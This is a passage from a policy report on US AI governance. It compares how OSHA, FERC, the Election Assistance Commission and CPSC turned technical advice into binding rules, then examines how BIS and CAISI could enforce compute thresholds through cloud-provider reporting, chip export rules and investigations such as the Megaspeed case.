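BIS could also write a CAISI test into its own regulation by reference. Federal publishing rules limit the reference to the edition the government approved, so a revised test has no effect until BIS amends the regulation. That could leave BIS enforcing a test that every new model passes. A better regulation would set the level of capability, such as matching a group of human experts on a defined kind of attack, and let CAISI replace the individual tasks. Companies would argue that making the tasks harder or easier changes the rule. BIS could weaken that argument by including the replacement procedure in the regulation when it first asks for comments.

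## Turning technical advice into binding rules

American agencies have turned other bodies' technical work into law for decades, at very different speeds. Federal regulators got a mandatory standard for protecting electrical substations less than nine months after they asked for one. Government scientists recommended a limit on silica dust in 1974, but it did not become law until 2016. The table lists four pairs of agencies that divide the work this way.

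| Subject | Who writes the technical content | Who makes it binding | What the law asks of the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace dust and chemicals | National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | OSHA may use a recommendation or ignore it |
| The electric grid | North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Approve a standard or return it, giving "due weight" to NERC's expertise |
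| Voting machines | NIST and an advisory committee | Election Assistance Commission (EAC), and then the states | Adopt guidelines only if three of the four commissioners agree |
| Mattress fires | NIST | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Make its own findings on risk and cost |

### Limits on workplace dust and chemicals

NIOSH and OSHA date from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. OSHA, in the Department of Labor, writes and enforces workplace rules. NIOSH, a research institute in the Department of Health and Human Services, recommends how much of a substance workers can safely breathe. NIOSH publishes its recommendations and the evidence for them in "criteria documents", which it sends to the Labor Department, but the Act doesn't require OSHA to reply.

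OSHA has turned few of NIOSH's recommendations into binding rules. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, lists the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. Only 23 dealt with health, and some of those covered noise, respirators or infected needles. OSHA wrote individual standards for 11 different substances in those 30 years, although NIOSH had recommended limits for hundreds.

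Even when OSHA set a limit, it did not always adopt the one NIOSH recommended. Its 1987 limit for benzene is ten times the level NIOSH recommends. OSHA has to show that employers in each affected industry can meet a limit and afford it, while NIOSH can recommend a limit without showing either.

In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule covering more than 400 air contaminants. The rule took only 15 months, the fastest of the 58 standards, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that existing exposure was a significant risk and that the new limit was feasible. During the same project NIOSH had adopted its own recommended limits for about 450 chemicals, according to its *1988 OSHA PEL Project Update*, and those limits survived because they were only advice.

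OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to develop and issue a standard. Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main explanations. First, Congress and successive presidents had kept adding procedural steps, such as a small-business panel that takes about eight months. Second, priorities changed with each new head of OSHA, who typically stayed about three years. In the late 1990s, nearly 50 of the agency's standards staff worked on a rule on repetitive-strain injuries, compared with five people on a normal project, and Congress then canceled the rule. Third, courts review OSHA's evidence more strictly than that of most agencies, so OSHA collects more of it.

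Much of that evidence comes from visits to workplaces. OSHA can inspect a workplace to enforce a rule, but when researching a new one, it generally visits only employers who agree. CAISI similarly depends on developers' agreement for access to unreleased American models.

GAO's only formal recommendation was that OSHA and NIOSH work together more closely. The two agencies had sometimes duplicated work, as when both assessed the risk of hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes cancer. OSHA officials thought that sharing risk assessments could save several months per standard. Sharing them is worthwhile, but it would remove only a small part of a 93-month process. Most of the delay came after the scientists had given their advice or had nothing to do with their work.

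Deadlines seem to have helped more. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. The comparison probably overstates the effect of deadlines, because Congress tends to set them when a rule already has support, and it exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures. For example, a 2000 law gave OSHA six months to revise its rule on infected needles, but OSHA had already started the work.

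Silica is the clearest case of the government taking a long time to act on good advice. Workers breathe silica dust when they cut stone or concrete, and it causes lung disease and cancer. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air. OSHA's limit was about twice that in factories and about five times that on construction sites. OSHA's staff began working on a new rule in 1997, and the draft reached the White House budget office in early 2011. The office's review was supposed to take about three months but took two and a half years.

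In 2012, a witness told the Senate HELP Committee that OSHA would need at least three more years to issue a rule limiting workers' exposure to silica dust. The witness cited an OSHA estimate that the limit NIOSH recommended would prevent 60 deaths a year. OSHA issued the rule in March 2016, setting the limit NIOSH had recommended 42 years earlier. By then, OSHA expected the rule to save more than 600 lives a year.

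A regulator required to answer technical advice promptly can still take years to issue a rule, as happened in mine safety. When the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sends a recommendation with supporting criteria to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), MSHA has 60 days to propose a rule, refer the matter to an advisory committee or publish its reasons for doing neither. In 1995 NIOSH recommended cutting the limit on coal dust roughly in half. MSHA replied in 1996 that it would develop a rule, but because the law set no deadline for the final rule, it did not lower the limit until 2014, when it cut it by a quarter.

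OSHA also shows the danger of adopting standards quickly without a way to update them. In its first two years, the agency could turn existing industry and federal standards into law without the usual procedures. Hundreds of its requirements still cite or are based on about 200 industry standards, and most have never changed. Inspectors sometimes have to cite employers who follow the newest industry standard because the law still contains the old one. An AI law that adopted today's CAISI tests in its first month could have the same problem within a year.

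### The electric grid: a fast standard and a slow one

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At the time, utilities followed NERC's reliability standards voluntarily. In 2005 Congress made the standards mandatory and put FERC, an independent federal commission, in charge of approving them.

NERC is a nonprofit, and the power industry helps draft its standards and votes on them. Its job under the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* section (2011) is "to establish and enforce reliability standards" subject to FERC's review. NERC can therefore fine a utility itself, although FERC can overturn the fine or bring its own case. CAISI has no comparable power, so grid regulation is a better model for writing rules than for separating testers from enforcers.

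FERC can approve a proposed standard, return it for more work, or order NERC to write a standard on a "specific matter". But *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, a law journal article, explains that FERC has no authority to rewrite a standard itself. The article examines how specific FERC's orders can be, because a very detailed order would amount to rewriting. FERC has usually described the problem, often suggested a solution, and let NERC propose an equally effective alternative.

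FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it does not have to defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. The phrase is vague, but in practice FERC needs a technical reason to reject NERC's engineering. This helps NERC even when its draft is merely convenient for the utilities that voted for it.

The physical-security standard moved quickly once FERC ordered it. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. Little happened at the federal level for most of a year, until press coverage and letters from senators put pressure on FERC. On March 7, 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard. NERC delivered one in 77 days, and FERC approved it on November 20.

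The standard covered only the most critical sites and did not prescribe particular walls or cameras. Each owner had to identify its critical substations, have an outside party check the list, assess the threats and write a security plan. The draft applied to substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC objected that owners might read that word too narrowly. It approved the standard but ordered NERC to remove the word, which NERC did the next year.

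Rules for cold weather took much longer. In February 2011, power plants froze in Texas and the Southwest, and more than four million customers lost electricity. That August, the staffs of FERC and NERC jointly recommended better preparation for winter, including possible mandatory standards. FERC did not order any, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. After another cold spell in 2018, a second joint report called for a mandatory standard, and NERC began to draft one.

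The draft was unfinished when a much worse storm hit Texas in February 2021. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. FERC approved the first cold-weather standards that August, ten years after the first recommendation, and they took effect in April 2023.

Those standards mainly required power plants to have plans and train staff. In February 2023, FERC approved a stronger standard that required many plants to be able to run in extreme cold, but it thought the exemptions were too vague and ordered NERC to tighten them. NERC's next version needed more changes, and FERC approved the third in September 2025. Such delays are a drawback of barring the regulator from rewriting standards, because if the technical body keeps returning a weak draft, the regulator can only send it back or approve it and order more changes.

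Both cases involved the same agencies and statute, but in 2014 FERC used its power to order a standard and set a date, whereas in 2011 it left the matter to staff recommendations. Cost also mattered. The security standard affected few substations, mostly owned by utilities that could recover the money through regulated rates. Winter equipment would have cost many power plant owners money, and some of them operated in a competitive Texas market where they had no guarantee of recovering it. Plant owners also vote on NERC's standards, so the ten-year delay partly shows the risk of letting companies vote on their own rules.

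### Voting machines and a commission without commissioners

The disputed Florida count of 2000 led Congress to create the Election Assistance Commission in 2002. The commission adopts the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, which describe how voting machines should work and how laboratories should test them. NIST's director chairs the 15-member committee that helps draft the guidelines, and NIST's staff provide technical support. Two larger advisory boards and the public comment on the draft before the commissioners vote.

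The federal guidelines are not binding on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)* (2026) reports that 41 states had made some part of the federal testing and certification program mandatory by July 2025. These state laws make NIST's work binding, but only in the edition the commission has adopted.

The commission has adopted three editions, in December 2005, March 2015 and February 2021. It needs three votes to act, and it has lost the ability to cast them three times:

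- From December 2010 to January 2015 it had too few members, and for three of those years it had none at all. The Senate confirmed no new commissioners until December 2014, partly because some senators wanted to abolish the agency.
- From March 2018 to February 2019 it had two members. Nextgov's *States might miss new voting system specs for 2020* (2019) reported that a new edition with a focus on cybersecurity had been developed in 2018 but could not move forward.
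- Since July 9, 2026 it has had none. One commissioner resigned in April, and the White House removed two of the others in July and allowed the third to resign.

The first gap clearly delayed the standards, since new commissioners adopted the waiting update less than three months after they arrived in January 2015. But the gap accounts for only about four of the nine years between the first and second editions. NIST and the drafting committee delivered a complete rewrite in 2007, when the commission had enough members to vote, but the commission never adopted it. The 2018 gap also delayed work by about 11 months, and the restored commission then took another two years to adopt the third edition.

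The effects on voting machines lasted even longer. Congress had given states money to replace their old machines by 2004, or by 2006 with an extension, but no manufacturer had a system certified to the 2005 guidelines until February 2009.

In 2019 election officials and others suggested a sensible fix in which the commissioners would vote on a five-page statement of principles and the staff would update the detailed technical requirements beneath it. At a May hearing several witnesses advised against requiring a full vote for technical changes, according to Route Fifty's *Keeping voting security standards from bureaucracy* (2019). The commission's lawyers doubted that its founding statute allowed this arrangement, and the commission dropped the idea. Congress could have settled the question with a sentence in the original law.

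By 2026 the gap was blocking the president's own instructions. In March 2025 Trump ordered the commission to amend the guidelines to require paper ballots and restrict barcodes on them. The staff drafted an update and the technical committee met to discuss it, but the July removals left no one who could adopt it. The Election Assistance Commission's *Commission Operations in the Absence of Commissioners* (2026) confirms that the staff may keep developing policy for future commissioners but cannot adopt new or modified guidelines. They can still certify machines under the existing program. An agency without a decision-maker can therefore keep applying its old tests indefinitely, which is tolerable for ballot scanners but would be much worse for AI models.

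### A mattress test that became law

NIST's work on mattresses is the closest of the four to what CAISI might do, because NIST developed a test and an enforcing agency required mattresses to pass it. A 1972 rule already required mattresses to resist cigarettes but not open flames, and a burning mattress could fill a house with hot, toxic smoke within minutes.

According to NIST, the work began when the mattress manufacturers' trade association asked it to lay the groundwork for a new standard. NIST's researchers burned several sets of sheets and blankets, measured the heat, and built a pair of gas burners that reproduced it. They then burned mattresses and measured how much heat reached other parts of a room. A mattress fire that peaked above about 600 kilowatts would reliably ignite soft materials almost anywhere in an ordinary bedroom. The chance that the whole room would catch fire fell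 substantially if the peak stayed below 400 kilowatts.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Standard for the Flammability (Open Flame) of Mattress Sets* (2006) limits how fast a burning mattress can release heat. Testers apply one burner to the top of the mattress for 70 seconds and another to its side for 50. The mattress must stay under 200 kilowatts for 30 minutes and release no more than 15 megajoules of heat in the first ten. Ordinary twin mattresses had peaked above 2,000 kilowatts. NIST's measurements showed roughly where the danger began, and the commission chose the limit by deciding how large a safety margin the public should pay for.

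The statute required the CPSC to justify that decision by finding that voluntary standards would not be enough, that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk. The agency announced the project in October 2001, proposed the rule in January 2005 and issued it in March 2006, with effect from July 2007. The process took 53 months from announcement to final rule, about as long as OSHA's standards with deadlines. The final rule came 14 months after the proposal, compared with an average of 39 months at OSHA.

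Several things helped. When companies questioned technical details in their comments, the CPSC hired NIST to run more experiments on factors such as humidity and the size of the burner holes. Manufacturers were already building prototypes that burned far less fiercely. California had also made the same basic test mandatory in January 2005, so any company that sold mattresses there had to redesign them anyway. Small firms could use a design that another company had tested, which mattered because all but 12 of the industry's 522 firms had fewer than 500 employees.

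### How many lives the mattress rule saved

Mattresses last more than a decade, so researchers had to wait to find out whether the rule worked. Gilbert, Butry and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 16 CFR Part 1633 on Bed Fire Outcomes*, compared 2005–2006 with 2015–2016. Raw counts of bed fires could mislead, because smoke alarms, candles and smoking habits also changed. They therefore used fires in upholstered furniture, which contains similar materials but did not fall under the rule, as a control:

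δ = (bed-fire deaths after ÷ furniture-fire deaths after) ÷ (bed-fire deaths before ÷ furniture-fire deaths before)

If the rule had done nothing and other causes affected both kinds of fire equally, δ would be about 1. For deaths in bed fires that began with a flame, δ was 0.18, a fall of 82%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 52% to 93%, because these deaths are so rare that a few cases can change the estimate. The number of these fires fell by only 12%, which fits a rule that makes fires smaller without preventing them. A second method, which used sales figures to estimate how many old mattresses people had replaced, gave a similar result.

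The headline estimate that the rule prevented about 65 deaths a year in 2015 and 2016 is uncertain because the study reports conflicting totals. Its summary gives 170 or 214 deaths prevented over those two years, depending on the method, while its conclusions give 59 or 75. Each figure in the summary is about 2.9 times its counterpart, which suggests two different ways of scaling up from the fire departments in the sample. The annual number could therefore be anywhere from about 30 to 107 before allowing for statistical error.

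The control is also valid only if nothing else affected furniture fires and bed fires differently. When Gilbert and colleagues measured deaths per bed fire and allowed for mattress replacement, the fall was 46% and no longer statistically significant. Because NIST was evaluating a rule based on its own test, an outside replication would be useful. Even so, deaths from flames dropped substantially and deaths from cigarettes showed no clear drop, as one would expect from the rule's design.

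The CPSC had forecast 240 to 270 fewer deaths a year once people had replaced all their old mattresses. Open flames had caused only about 110 of the yearly deaths that it thought the rule could affect, so most of the forecast depended on preventing deaths in fires that began in other ways, mainly with cigarettes. But Gilbert and colleagues found almost no change in deaths from cigarette fires. The rule probably achieved its main purpose but fell well short of the forecast that had helped to justify it. An AI regulator should plan to measure results from the start and expect some of its early estimates to be wrong by a similar margin.

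### Designing the link between CAISI and an enforcing agency

In all four cases, doing nothing left the old rule in place. OSHA could leave NIOSH's silica limit unadopted without legal consequence until somebody sued, and the Election Assistance Commission could block an update by not acting on it. A law connecting CAISI to a regulator could reverse this for routine matters. For example, if CAISI replaced a test that had become too easy, the new one could take effect after 60 days unless the regulator objected in writing.

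This default is safest for tests that measure a capability level already fixed by regulation. A new level is a policy choice and would normally need notice and comment. For new levels, Congress could borrow from both the mine law and FERC's order on substations by giving the regulator one deadline for answering CAISI and another for finishing the rule. If the regulator missed a deadline, someone could at least ask a court to enforce it. But deadlines pull staff away from other work, as MSHA officials told GAO, so a law with a deadline for everything would have little effect on priorities.

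FERC can return a standard but cannot rewrite it, which prevents it from quietly changing technical work. Under the same rule, a Secretary of Commerce who thought a CAISI test was unfair to a favored company would have to send it back with reasons, and CAISI could answer them. Setting a danger level is a political decision, however, and the ban on rewriting would give the testers too much control over it. The mattress case suggests a better division, in which CAISI describes how the risk changes at different levels and the regulator picks one.

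The regulator should also be able to approve an imperfect standard and order improvements by a deadline, as FERC did with substations. Otherwise it must choose between a weak rule and none. NERC's repeated cold-weather drafts show that this power has limits, so Congress might let the regulator write the provision itself if the technical body fails twice. That would weaken the protection against editing, but only in those cases.

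Someone also has to be in office to make the decision. A single official doesn't need a quorum, but the post can be vacant. The FRONTIER Act makes the odd choice to let the Secretary appoint the new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which would help here because a replacement could start at once. Delegating in advance also helps. When FERC was about to lose its quorum in February 2017, it gave its staff extra powers to handle routine filings, and it got through six months without enough members to vote. The Election Assistance Commission's lawyers doubted that its staff could update technical requirements even when the commission had members, so an AI law should specify what CAISI and the regulator's staff may do on their own.

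The industry's support may have mattered most for the mattress rule, and legal drafting can't create that support. Pressure from the states can help create it, though. California's test gave mattress manufacturers a reason to prefer one national standard, and state AI laws may give frontier developers the same reason. If a federal law displaces the state rules before its own standards exist, it removes some of that pressure.

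### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The silica limit NIOSH recommended in 1974 was still usable when OSHA adopted it in 2016 because silica dust had not changed. A test of AI capabilities, by contrast, can become obsolete before an ordinary rulemaking reaches its proposal. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If that rate continued, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 3,000 during an average OSHA rulemaking of 93 months (2^(93/8)) and by a factor of about 100 during the mattress rulemaking. Only the substation standard would have arrived after roughly one halving. The estimate may overstate progress, especially for small models, but even a much slower rate would make most of these timetables useless for setting a compute threshold.

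The substation standard was also quick partly because it required little technical detail. Owners had to assess their own risks, get an outside check and write a plan, much as the FRONTIER Act would require developers to write safety frameworks. Regulators could probably put similar AI rules into force quickly. A numerical limit on what a model may do would be more like the mattress rule, which required years of experiments first.

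The small number of companies has advantages as well as drawbacks. OSHA covers more than eight million workplaces in nearly every industry and has to study feasibility industry by industry. A regulator with about five frontier developers could visit all of them in a month. It would be more like MSHA, whose inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. MSHA officials told GAO that these visits and the narrower range of workplaces keep their knowledge current. The regulator's economic analysis would probably also be shorter.

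But when an industry has only five important companies, each one's cooperation matters a great deal. The top four mattress makers produced almost 60% of American output, but the CPSC could still have tested its ideas on hundreds of other manufacturers. If one frontier developer refuses to cooperate with CAISI, CAISI loses a large part of the evidence. A NERC-style vote would be especially risky, because three companies could block a standard, or write one that suits them and keeps out a sixth company. Any rule would also affect so few firms that each could plausibly claim the regulator had targeted it.

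Regulators in the older fields could also count the harm. Fire departments recorded deaths before and after the mattress rule, and engineers could examine the plants that froze in Texas. Nobody can compare the number of AI catastrophes from one decade to the next, and the proposed laws are meant to prevent them before there are any to count. CAISI would have to rely on substitutes such as test scores, near misses and incident reports. These can show that a safeguard is failing, but relying on them would make it harder to satisfy a court that demanded the kind of proof OSHA needed for each of its 400 chemicals.

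## Checking compliance at cloud providers and AI developers

A developer that crosses a compute threshold without reporting it has broken the law, but an enforcing agency can act only if the violation is detected. The bills before Congress mostly rely on developers to report themselves. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has a record of their use, and comparing that record with the developer's own report is probably the cheapest check available.

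The check has five steps, and no single organization has the skills for all of them.

| Step | Who does it | Skill required | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Cloud provider | Tracing a company's owners, as banks do | A shell company or reseller hides the real user |
| Add up its use | Cloud provider | Reading billing and chip records | The customer spreads the work over several providers |
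| Report a crossing | Provider and developer | Ordinary compliance work | The customer stops just under the line |
| Check the report | Enforcing agency, such as BIS | Investigators, auditors and lawyers | Too few staff, or superiors who delay the case |
| Judge what the workload was | Technical body, such as CAISI | Engineers who have trained large models | Training resembles ordinary use |

### Following one training run

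If a developer needs 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and rents half of them from each of two cloud companies, each company sees only about 5×10^25 operations and has nothing to report. Someone would need both companies' records to calculate the total and find that it reached the threshold.

Providers would therefore have to report to a common recipient well before a customer reaches the legal limit. If they reported customers at 10^25 operations, a developer would have to split its computing among more than ten providers to reach the limit unreported. A customer at that level has used about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost around $14 million at $2 an hour. Providers already know customers of that size by name, so reporting them should take little extra work.

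Splitting a training run across data centers used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual. A frontier developer would probably still lose time this way, but a regulator can no longer assume that one run occupies one building. A developer can also split the work by stage, with the main training at one provider and the reinforcement learning at another. The reports would then have to identify the model as well as the account, and only the developer can say which model it is.

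Shell companies make it hard for cloud providers to identify their customers. A provider can easily confirm that a customer exists as a company, but finding out who owns it is much harder. The federal ownership registry is little help to American providers, because the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025. Providers have to rely on the customer's own documents and on clues such as who pays the bill and where users log in from.

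Customers may doctor the documents too. Fortune (2026) describes court records from an alleged chip-smuggling conspiracy in which one participant told another to delete every reference to China because they would attract the US government's attention. Investigators were able to obtain these messages, but a cloud provider can't.

In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that applies the export license requirement for advanced chips based on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement simply by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, but the guidance does little against a customer that conceals its parent.

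American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a separate crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report. An AI law could likewise prohibit developers from dividing a run among providers to avoid a report, even if every provider's figures were correct. The enforcing agency would still have to prove the motive, which is difficult when a developer can say that no single provider had enough chips. Random checks on customers somewhat below the threshold would help.

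Finance is a less encouraging precedent for customer verification in computing than *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests. The paper, which is about how governments could pause AI development, calls customer verification for computing a natural extension of its success in finance. But American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. If a computing rule required providers to report anything suspicious, their lawyers would tell them to report nearly everything. A rule can avoid this by requiring a few numbers about very large customers instead.

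### What a provider can see, and what it cannot

Cloud providers know how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how much data the chips exchanged. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this information is often enough to distinguish training from running a finished model, without reading the customer's code or data. During training, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange updates. Serving a finished model to the public involves many smaller jobs, and their number rises and falls with demand.

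Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving users, because a model attempting problems looks from outside like a model answering users. An engineer may need the job's settings and logs to tell which it was. BIS could subpoena those logs, and CAISI could read them. But reading a computing cluster's records takes different skills from testing models, so CAISI would need to hire people who have run large training jobs.

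Logs can also be false. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a stronger check in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the whole run, and an inspector repeats short stretches of it to see whether each snapshot leads to the next. An invented record would fail unless the developer had done roughly the computation it described. The inspector would need suitable chips and access to the training data, so a company would want the inspection done on its own premises or in a very secure laboratory. No regulator yet does this routinely.

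The largest developers create a more basic difficulty. Google, Meta and xAI train on their own chips, so they have no outside provider to keep a second record. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to developers in which they have invested, which makes them awkward witnesses. In these cases the enforcing agency needs evidence from somebody else:

- Chipmakers' sales records show how many chips a company bought.
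- Electricity records show roughly how many are running. With servers and cooling, 32,000 H100s draw something like 45 megawatts, which the local utility will certainly notice.
- Employees know what the company trained, if the law protects them when they report it.

Chip sales and power use show only how much computing capacity a company has, so an agency has to inspect the company on site to find out what it trained. This is a good argument for placing government evaluators inside the few companies that own the largest clusters.

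### From a proposal in 2023 to a bill that expired

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government set a compute threshold that changes over time, tell providers what to record and whom to report, build enough capacity to run and enforce the scheme with industry, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar. They argued that customer verification is more precise than other controls because a provider can refuse one customer while still serving everyone else.

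The next year, Heim and his coauthors proposed a larger role for the provider. Besides keeping records and verifying what customers do, it would secure the models on its machines and enforce the rules by cutting off violators. A provider can act quickly, since closing an account takes minutes. But leaving enforcement to a private company is risky, because the provider may compete with the customer or depend on the customer for a large share of its revenue. A sensible law would have the provider report and let the government decide when to cut someone off.

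Commerce put a narrower version into its proposed rule of January 2024. American providers would have to check the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and certify their procedures to the department every year. A provider that learned a foreign customer was training a large model with dangerous cyber uses would generally have 15 days to report it. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later. Under the rule, it could also restrict accounts from a particular country or customer.

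Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump's 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remains in force, but the reports on AI training came from a Biden order that Trump revoked. A later Commerce Secretary could finalize the identity checks without new legislation, but the training reports might need a new order or statute to survive a court challenge. Either way, the reports would not cover American developers.

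The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have covered American developers as well. Senators from both parties, led by Mitt Romney, introduced it on December 19, 2024. It would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, led by a new Under Secretary. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of AI computing power would have had to vet customers and report to the office. The office would also have reviewed the safeguards on frontier models and could have blocked their release.

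The advantage of this design is that the same officials would have received both the cloud reports and the developers' notices. They could have noticed the same day if a provider reported a very large customer but no developer had declared a model. BIS and CAISI would need an agreement on sharing confidential data to do the same. The bill expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after its introduction, so nobody knows whether the office would have attracted enough engineers to use the reports.

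### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

A binding rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on remote use of advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS also expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers' ownership.

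The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data center in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of their capacity to a Chinese company, it must then get a license. Data centers that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing future chip supplies.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or 300 of the newer Blackwell chips. In 90 days, 760 H100s would do about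 2.4×10^24 useful operations, roughly a fortieth of the American bills' training threshold. This limit is much lower than any that members of Congress have suggested for domestic developers.

The limit counts capacity at one site or across "linked" data centers, which share work as a single system. A Chinese customer with 700 H100s at one site and 700 at another would exceed the limit if the sites were linked, and might stay under it if they were not. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the chips that serve such customers. That may be legitimate compliance, but someone trying to evade the rule would take the same step. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs a network engineer to determine whether the sites worked together.

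The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products or videos a person sees. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so a customer could claim to be training a recommender system while training a language model. Someone will have to inspect the workload to enforce this exemption.

Neither the rule's summary nor its account of the main changes gives CAISI a part, though it would be an obvious choice for that job. The technical contact is an official in BIS's division for AI, computers and telecommunications. BIS must now enforce the rule, but it had a limited role in writing it. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

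BIS used outside testers for an earlier rule. In January 2026 it began reviewing license applications case by case for certain chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200. The rule requires independent testers in the United States to verify each product's performance and security, and the Chinese buyer to screen its customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It also requires safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). BIS could accept a technical judgment from CAISI in much the same way.

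A license is required only when the company sending or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. A letter from senators, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, quotes BIS guidance that "self-blinding" does not protect a company and can make its penalty worse. To prove self-blinding, an investigator still needs time to read the company's emails.

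### How much BIS can check

BIS has had roughly 600 employees in recent years to cover all controlled American exports, from machine tools to satellites. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, Commerce asked for nearly $152 million more to hire 290 enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call (2026). That is almost $500,000 a position, including whatever equipment and offices the agents need. Lutnick told Congress that the agents would bring in much more than that in fines.

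Experienced staff may be harder to hire. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and that approvals were taking months. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on examining almost every application himself. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* adds that BIS had taken on tariff investigations at the same time. A Reuters story carried by Maritime Logistics Professional reported that the acting head of export enforcement had also retired and that posts for export control officers in China were unfilled.

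Those officers do much of the physical checking abroad. In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised. BIS did about 1,500 such checks worldwide in fiscal 2023. That year, Fist and Grunewald's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* noted that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region where smugglers were already active.

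Counting chips does not necessarily require a large staff. If a tenth of a data center's chips were missing, an inspector who checked 29 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^29). The inspector would need the seller's list of serial numbers and the right to choose which ones to check. An operator warned of a visit could still borrow chips for the day, so visits have to be unannounced or frequent. Even a complete count shows only that the chips are present, not whether a customer in another country is using them remotely.

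### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023 onwards, including more than 136,000 chips (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026)). The hardware's value is about twenty times BIS's annual budget. American investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

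BIS noticed suspicious activity through Commerce's own monitoring, and an investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

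Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six apparent affiliates on the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after the visit. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the delay by saying that "commerce has the pen". Under the rules, a committee of several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result, which seems to have mattered more than the votes in this case.

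The reasons for the delay are disputed. According to a New York Times report summarized in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents in August 2025 and told them that Kessler had permitted the contact. The agents declined to meet the general counsel. A Commerce official said Kessler told the agents to keep following proper procedure, but some officials thought the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

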